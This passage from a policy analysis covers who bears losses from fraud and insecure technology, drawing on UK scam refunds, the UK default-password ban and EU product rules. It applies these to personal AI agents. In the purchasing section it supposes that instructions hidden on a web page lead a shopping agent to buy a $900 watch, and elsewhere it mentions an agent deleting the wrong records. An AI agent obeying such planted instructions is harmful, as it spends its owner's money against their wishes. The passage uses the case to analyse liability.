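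The bank can also prevent losses that no customer can. Suppose each of a bank's million customers has a 0.1% chance a year of losing $500 to fraud, so expected losses total $500,000 a year. A new security check would cost the bank $200,000 a year and stop 80% of the fraud. If customers bear the losses, the check saves the bank nothing, and each customer's expected loss is only 50 cents a year, which they can't reduce by installing the check themselves. If the bank bears the losses, it spends $200,000 to save $400,000. Raising the private share, *s*, works here because the party that pays can also redesign the system.

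### Whether protected customers take less care

Customers might become careless if they expect a refund, as British banks did when customers bore the losses. A recent British policy offers some evidence. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who didn't take enough care.

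Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that losses in the policy's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This suggests the policy helped, because the firms facing the largest bills improved most. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and the policy applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

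Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) also sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious, based on data up to the first quarter of 2026.

These are weak tests of carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply, so they may have refunded careless customers too. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and it could hardly have made the others careless. The evaluation supports the claim that refunds make banks more careful, but it can't show how customers would behave if they all expected refunds.

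Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. But some of the fraud may have moved to scams that send money abroad, which the policy doesn't cover. Losses from these scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the policy caused that whole increase, it reduced losses by only £34 million overall, which is less than firms' extra costs. Frontier Economics couldn't determine how much fraud had moved. It also thinks fraud would have grown without the policy, in which case the true benefit is larger.

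### Banning a shared password

A government can also act before there is a loss to refund, by stopping manufacturers from selling devices with insecure default settings. If every camera of one model ships with the password "admin", anyone who knows this can get into the cameras whose owners haven't changed it. The usual advice is to change the password, but owners may skip this chore.

Britain has banned such passwords in consumer devices since 29 April 2024. *Regulations*, the government's guide for businesses, lists three requirements:

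- no universal default or easily guessable passwords;
- published information on how to report a security flaw;
- a published minimum period for security updates.

The law binds manufacturers, importers and retailers. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for connected devices, explains that each device must have its own password or let its owner set one. Printing a different password on every camera protects owners without any extra work on their part, while owners who have to choose one have a small task at setup and may still choose badly.

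The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law and can order a business to fix a problem, stop sales, recall products or pay a fine, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024). The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the standards body BSI (2024). OPSS says it publishes its enforcement actions, but its lists for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 include none under this law. The listed actions mostly concern building materials and toys. OPSS may have persuaded some firms to comply without formal action.

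It is hard to tell how much the ban has changed passwords. *Am I Just Dumb?* cites research that found manuals for 170 connected devices, about eight of which (4.7%) described a default password. The ban may have helped keep the number low, but default passwords may already have been uncommon, and manuals can leave them out.

The evidence on the second requirement is better. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.5% of 491 manufacturers worldwide gave security researchers a way to report flaws, up from 24% in 2023. At three UK retailers, every manufacturer in a sample of popular products did so. Moor, who heads the industry group that published the research, attributes the retailers' results directly to the UK law. The law probably contributed, but the worldwide share had been rising since 2018, when it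 was 9.7%.

Compliance was poor at first. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that the testing company SafeShark checked 124 products around the time the law took effect and found that 74% broke at least one requirement. In August 2026, the government was still collecting businesses' views for its interim review, according to the IoT Security Foundation.

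A similar ban for agents could cover control pages that accept connections from the internet without a strong, unique credential. OpenClaw already generates one automatically, so owners wouldn't have to do anything. A ban works best when the insecure option has no value to the user, as with a password shared by every camera. Banning broad access would be much harder, because many people want an agent so that it can use their email and spend their money.

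As it stands, the UK law wouldn't apply to most agents. It covers connected devices but excludes most laptops and desktop computers, where many people install agents.

### Which agents the EU's rules cover

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as devices. *Am I Just Dumb?* notes that the act requires products to be secure by default and protected against unauthorised access, although it doesn't mention passwords directly. On the timetable Moor gives, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. Most other duties, including secure defaults, apply from December 2027. As of December 2026, the vendor of an agent that the act covers has to report actively exploited flaws but doesn't yet have to make the agent secure by default.

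The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defective product, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product, even if the software runs on the vendor's servers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

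The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, and leaves out some of the most likely losses from a personal agent.

| What a defective agent did | Can the person harmed claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deleted someone's family photos | Yes, if the loss has a cost, such as paying to recover them |
| Deleted a company's customer records | No, because the data was for professional use |
| Paid the wrong firm | No, because the loss is purely financial |
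| Disclosed a medical record | Not for the disclosure alone, but possibly for psychological harm that a doctor recognises |

Other laws, such as contract and data protection law, may still provide compensation. Even where the directive applies, the person usually has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases, including when the technical details make the defect excessively difficult to prove.

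The two laws also differ in which agents they cover.

| Agent | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent with an app | Covered | Covers the app and the vendor's servers it needs |
| Commercial agent used only through a website | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Free open-source agent with no commercial activity | Not covered | Not covered |
| Commercial product that includes that open-source agent | Covered | Covered, if sold as software or a device |

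A product can be commercial even if users don't pay, for instance if the vendor makes money from their personal data. Muse and Dots are therefore much easier for the EU to regulate than a hobby project that someone gives away, as OpenClaw was when it began. The exemption lets volunteers share code without risking a ruinous claim. But the people who install such an agent, and have to set up most of its protection themselves, may have nobody to claim from if it goes wrong. (Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use have some lighter duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.)

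### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes, and instructions hidden on a web page lead it to order a $900 watch. If the agent used a debit card, Regulation E would limit the cardholder's loss only if the payment was unauthorised. It isn't clear that it was, because the cardholder gave the agent the card details and permission to shop.

Under the CFPB's guidance, if a customer gives a card to a relative or colleague who then spends more than agreed, the customer is liable for all of it until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a court treated the agent like that relative, the owner would bear the whole $900. The owner could reply that software isn't a person, or that whoever hid the instructions was the real thief. The bank could answer that the company running the agent counts as a person under the rule and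 had the owner's permission to pay.

Card networks offer more protection, but it depends on whether the payment counts as unauthorised. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*, a guide for banks, says that Visa and Mastercard require a form of "zero liability" for unauthorised payments. The UK's scam refunds wouldn't clearly help either when a criminal deceives the agent, because they don't cover card payments and apply when a criminal deceives the consumer.

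The owner may also have trouble cancelling the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no one reviewed what they did. The shop may accept a return, but a seller who planted the instructions probably won't.

Most respondents to SEON's survey who had an opinion thought the company behind an agent should take responsibility for fraud. Agent owners who count on the company to do so may skip precautions and then bear most of the loss themselves.

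Making vendors liable could give them a reason to secure their agents, but this depends on whether a user's approval releases them from liability. Anderson describes software firms that had clients sign off on every tiny change, mainly to make it harder for the clients to sue. Permission prompts can protect agent vendors in the same way. If a vendor escapes liability whenever the user has clicked "approve", it has a reason to show more prompts, even though users approve nearly all of them. A rule that held the vendor responsible for harmful purchases even when the user had approved them would give it a reason to prevent them, for example with better automatic review or a low default spending limit.

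### Insurance

Insurance reduces the share of losses a firm bears, which by itself weakens the firm's reason to be careful. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by charging less to firms that limit what their agents can access. To set those prices, they need to know how often agents cause losses and which precautions help, but there is little reliable data on either.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions that let insurers decline to cover harm arising from generative AI. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury and property damage, and not to cyber insurance.

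A cyber insurance policy's definition of an incident determines whether it covers an agent's mistake. A policy that pays for unauthorised access might cover losses from stolen tokens, as in the Drift theft, but not losses from an agent that used valid credentials to delete the wrong records. A firm that assumes it is insured may take too little care, just as a shopper who expects a refund may.

### What stricter rules would cost

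Liability and bans can delay useful products. Before the UK ban, manufacturers warned in *Cyber security of consumer IoT* that they might have to scrap stock, because the law also applied to products already in shops and warehouses. Agent vendors can usually avoid this by updating existing copies. But a vendor that has to refund bad purchases may release a shopping feature later or block more legitimate payments. In Tsoy's model, a standard that is too strict can lead firms to give up on AI. British banks' stronger fraud checks slowed some payments, though Frontier Economics found limited evidence of material harm to customers or businesses. The regulator's summary, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, reports no evidence that payment firms had left the market.

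Large firms can usually absorb these costs more easily. The UK's maximum fine for connected devices is £10 million for any firm with worldwide revenue below £250 million, which could exceed a small manufacturer's entire revenue. OPSS can set a much lower fine, but a small firm still has to pay for legal advice and paperwork. Newcomers already do worse on one requirement, providing a way to report flaws. Of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added to their sample in 2025, 24% had one, compared with 41% of the whole sample. Strict liability for agents could similarly favor Meta and OpenAI over a start-up with a safer design but no money to pay claims while it grows.

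Harm from an agent can also be hard to trace to one party. The $900 watch purchase might be the fault of the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, the author of an add-on, the website with the hidden instructions, or the owner who set no spending limit. An owner who had to prove which one was responsible would be in much the same position as Dorothy Judd.

The UK's refund policy avoids that problem by splitting the cost between the two banks in fixed shares, so the victim doesn't have to find out which bank could have stopped the scam. A rule for agent purchases could divide losses between the vendor and the payment firm in the same way, with the owner paying the first $50. This would give the vendor a reason to improve the agent and the payment firm a reason to improve its fraud checks. A fixed split would sometimes charge a careful company for another's mistake,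 and it wouldn't help the owner of a free agent that has no vendor.
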